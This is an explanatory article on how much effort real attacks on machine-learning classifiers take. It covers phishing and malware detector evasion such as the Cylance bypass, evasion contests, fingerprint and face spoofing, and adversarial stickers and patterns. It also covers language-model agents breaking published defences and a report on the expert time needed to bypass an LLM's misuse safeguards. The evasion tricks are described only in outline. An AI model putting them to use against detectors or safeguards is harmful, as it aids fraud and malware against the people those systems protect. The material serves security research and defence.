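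The tricks were simple, and none of them requires a gradient. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Removing a logo can also mislead several classifiers at once if they rely on it.

The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so nobody would have reviewed an attacker's page that the detector confidently accepted. The researchers note that they can't tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients or guesswork. Their evidence shows that simple tricks are common, but it can't rule out more sophisticated ones. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

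A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to convince a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised others as fake. A blurred logo may therefore get a page past the detector but lose the attacker most of the victims.

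Laboratory attacks on phishing detectors also seem to take little effort. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) reports that 30 queries per page were enough to defeat leading research detectors. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested only changes that a real phisher could make easily. These lowered the performance of some detectors by only 3–10% and did not affect others.

Part of this difference comes from what the attacker is allowed to change. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran Square Attack on a classifier of web addresses, using 150 queries per input. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98% to an average of 36% over perturbation budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations. But it changed the 48 numbers that describe an address, not the address itself. Each of these numbers can take only two or three values, so a small shift usually produces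 a description that no real address could have.

### Cylance and Proofpoint

Malware is harder to alter than a photograph. An attacker can change any pixel and still have a valid picture, but changing one byte of a program can make it crash (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*). One way around this is to add material that the program never uses.

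In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had bypassed a malware detector made by Cylance. Its researchers studied the product and found that it was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular video game. They added text from the game to malicious files. All ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 then got past the detector, as did close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and issued a fix. The attack required access to the product and time for skilled people to study it, but disguising each further file took almost no effort.

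The second case, also from 2019, involved Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into message headers. The security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. They used the copy to find words that improved a message's score, and those words also worked on the real filter. The main effort was collecting enough scored messages.

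Security researchers found and published both weaknesses, so neither case is evidence that criminals were using such methods. In both cases, the researchers found a general rule about the model that worked for many inputs, which is more useful to an attacker than a separate search for each file.

### Competitions that count queries

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition gives a clearer record of effort, because the organisers logged what entrants did. Entrants received malicious files that every detector recognised, and had to alter them to evade detection without changing what the files did. From 2020, the detectors were at least partly secret, and ties in the number of evasions went to the entrant who had made fewer queries.

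The table shows the winners' results. An evasion means getting one file past one detector.

| Contest | Detectors | Winner's evasions | Queries | Queries per evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 2020 | 3 | 150 of 150 | 741 | 4.9 |
| Phishing pages, 2021 | 7 | 70 of 70 | 320 | 4.6 |
| Malware, 2021 | 6 | 196; nobody had a perfect score | 600 | 3.1 |

Getting one file past every detector took about 15 queries in 2020 and 32 in the phishing contest, fewer than the 100 or more that Square Attack typically needs against a single image classifier. The winners needed so few because they understood how programs and web pages are built and could work out most of the attack before sending any queries.

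*No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes how its team won the 2020 contest. The team had inside knowledge, because it had built one of the three detectors and another was public. It got all 50 files past the first detector by hiding each malicious program inside a harmless-looking one. It defeated the second by making the outer program resemble the Windows Calculator, and the third by disguising the hidden contents. Each additional detector required a new idea, but the earlier changes still worked, so each detector added to the total effort rather than multiplying it.

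One of those detectors had won the contest's defence track. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the detector, which combined several kinds of classifier with a check on earlier queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted, but Ceschin and colleagues got every file past it.

Most entrants did far worse than the winners. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered, but only five got a working file past even one detector. Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* recounts that the runner-up had set out to learn about machine learning only that year. In 2021, the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 malware submissions, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the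 2021 MLSEC* (2021). A low average like this is a poor guide to the most skilled attacker, who may need only a few hundred queries.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the seven phishing detectors were versions of one model, each limiting the influence of more features than the last. A page that fooled the strictest version probably had a good chance against the rest, so we can't infer from the 320 queries how many an attacker would need against seven independent detectors.

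Query counts also hide people's time. Four teams got all ten phishing pages past all seven detectors:

| Final rank | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The winning team of two finished on the last day, so it spent at most 84 person-days, seven times as many. Nobody recorded how many hours the entrant or the team worked. The public leaderboard gave later teams a reason to save queries, because they knew they had to beat 608. The fourth team seems to have automated most of its work, so its 9,982 queries may have taken the least human effort. An attacker who pays little for queries but a lot for staff would probably prefer that approach.

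A test by Ceschin and colleagues shows that defending against altered files can greatly increase false alarms. Their own detector had missed all of their altered files from 2020. After they retrained it with 594 altered files from the previous year's contest, it caught all the 2020 files, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary Windows programs rose from 0.1% to 78.5%, which is too high for a product any company could sell.

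### How testing laboratories rate effort

Biometric testing has a formal way to combine different kinds of effort. The standard ISO/IEC 30107 describes how to test whether a fingerprint reader or face-recognition system detects fakes. ISO/IEC 19989 adds a security evaluation based on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Evaluators score an attack on the time, skill, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires, giving more points to more demanding attacks.

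The table shows ratings on the general Common Criteria scale for an imaginary attack, in which the attacker makes a false finger from a print the victim left on a glass. Biometric evaluations adapt that scale, so their totals could differ.

| Factor | Developing the method | Repeating it later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
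| Access | Moderately difficult: 4 | Moderately difficult: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

An attack that totals 10 to 13 points counts as "enhanced-basic" effort and one that totals 14 to 19 as moderate, while 25 or more is beyond the "high" level. Publishing a working method can therefore lower an attack's rating without any change to the product.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, uses a simpler scale for fakes. A layperson can make a level A fake within a day using ordinary equipment. A level B fake takes some skill and up to a week, and a level C fake takes longer and needs an expert. FIDO's certification tests use levels A and B, so a certified reader may still accept an expert's fake.

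These ratings measure the effort behind one attack, not how widely it can be used. A fake finger works against one victim, while the text that fooled Cylance's detector worked for hundreds of files.

### Physical attacks

The materials for a physical attack are often cheap. In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (2002), Matsumoto and colleagues made false fingers from gelatine, and all 11 fingerprint systems they tested accepted them in most attempts. Later fingerprint readers were harder to fool. Cisco's security group Talos reported in *Fingerprint cloning: Myth or reality?* (2020) that its false fingerprints unlocked devices about 80% of the time on average, but the project had a budget of $2,000 and took months. None of the fakes unlocked the Windows laptops Talos tested.

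In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames for about 22 cents a pair. A face-recognition network identified one male researcher wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The target network gave the sign the wrong label the team had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Both teams had white-box access to the networks, so most of the effort went into designing the pattern.

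Attackers can also mislead a system without searching for a pattern tailored to one model. Many robots and vehicles judge distance with stereo cameras, which match points between two pictures taken from slightly different positions. Repeated patterns make it easy to match the wrong points. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments in which black and white stripes made obstacles seem closer or farther away than they were. When the researchers projected a chequerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving system judged part of it to be close enough to trigger braking.

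The announcement gives no success rates. It reports the same weakness across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, so replacing one model with another may not help. Ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker. These systems estimate a distance instead of choosing a class, but a wrong distance can make a car brake just as a wrong label can. The researchers have developed defences that change how the systems handle repeated patterns.

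### AI agents and the price of expertise

The winners of these contests succeeded mainly through expertise, which AI agents could make much easier to obtain. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences for image classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its original value.

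| Model | Real research code (51 defences) | Simplified teaching code (24 defences) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12–18% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet reflects two counts in the paper, six and nine defences. Its attempts cost $0.51 each on average, or roughly $3 to $4 in model fees per real defence broken. That would pay for a few minutes of a specialist's time. These fees don't include the work of building the agent and getting the defences to run. Many other published defences still didn't run after people had spent hours on them.

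Many of the agents' failures had little to do with how robust the defences were. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked. Agents have become much more capable since early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with them today.

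In a newer and easier test, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave agents a medical prediction model and written instructions for four standard attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs, and the older GPT-4o completed 61%. The 18 runs cost $12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $8 with GPT-4.1 and $27 with GPT-4o. The agents didn't have to discover a weakness in an unfamiliar defence, so the perfect scores aren't comparable with the 21% in the earlier test. They do show that people can now carry out a known attack without being able to program it.

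The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two language models released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, bypassing the safeguards took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier model and over 7 hours on the later one.

### When an attack pays

A cheap attack may still not be worth making. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2022 exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of a malware campaign is building a tool that produces many different files with no common trait for defenders to block, not finding an adversarial input. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale. The AI researcher Battista Biggio replied that such attacks were still useful for showing which detection methods are weak.

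The argument can be put as a simple calculation:

profit = N × (p × G − m) − F

Here F is the cost of developing the attack, N is the number of times the attacker uses it, m is the cost of each use, p is the chance of success and G is the gain from a success. Suppose an attack costs $8,000 to develop and $0.10 per use, works 80% of the time and earns $1 per success. Each use then nets an average of $0.70, so the attacker needs about 11,400 uses to break even. If the defender blocks the attack after 5,000 uses, the attacker loses $4,500.

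Against a single target worth $50,000, the same attack would earn about $32,000 on average from one use. Expert work therefore makes most sense for a few valuable targets, or for a weakness that stays open for a long time. A spammer who earns very little per message has more reason to blur a logo and send another million messages. If AI agents reduce F from thousands of dollars to a few dollars, much smaller campaigns could also be profitable.

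Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) applied this reasoning to tests of classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They replaced the usual norm with the price of changing each feature, and used data such as card payments and social-media accounts. One of their attackers has a fixed budget, and another attacks only if the gain exceeds the cost by a chosen amount. If disguising a fraudulent payment costs $60, for example, the second attacker would ignore a $40 payment but disguise a $900 one. A norm would treat the two payments alike, so a defender using it might give up as much accuracy to protect the small payment as the large one.

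These calculations depend on prices that are hard to find. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 27% didn't mention costs. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. The attacker's gain is also a poor measure of the defender's loss. If a company pays a ransom after malware gets past its detector, the detector's maker may lose almost nothing, because its contract often excludes liability. The maker then has less reason to pay for a more robust model.

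We can't tell from public records how often attackers fool classifiers in practice. Companies have little reason to publish the evasions they catch, and they can't count the ones they miss. Even for known evasions, there is rarely a record of the attacker's hours, failed attempts or income. The contests recorded queries and submission dates, but their entrants worked for a modest reward. The top prize in 2020 was $2,500 in cloud-computing credits, according to *Machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (Microsoft, 2020), and Mosquera, who came second in both malware tracks in 2021, took part in his free time. A criminal group with a more valuable target could put in far more work than either contest recorded.
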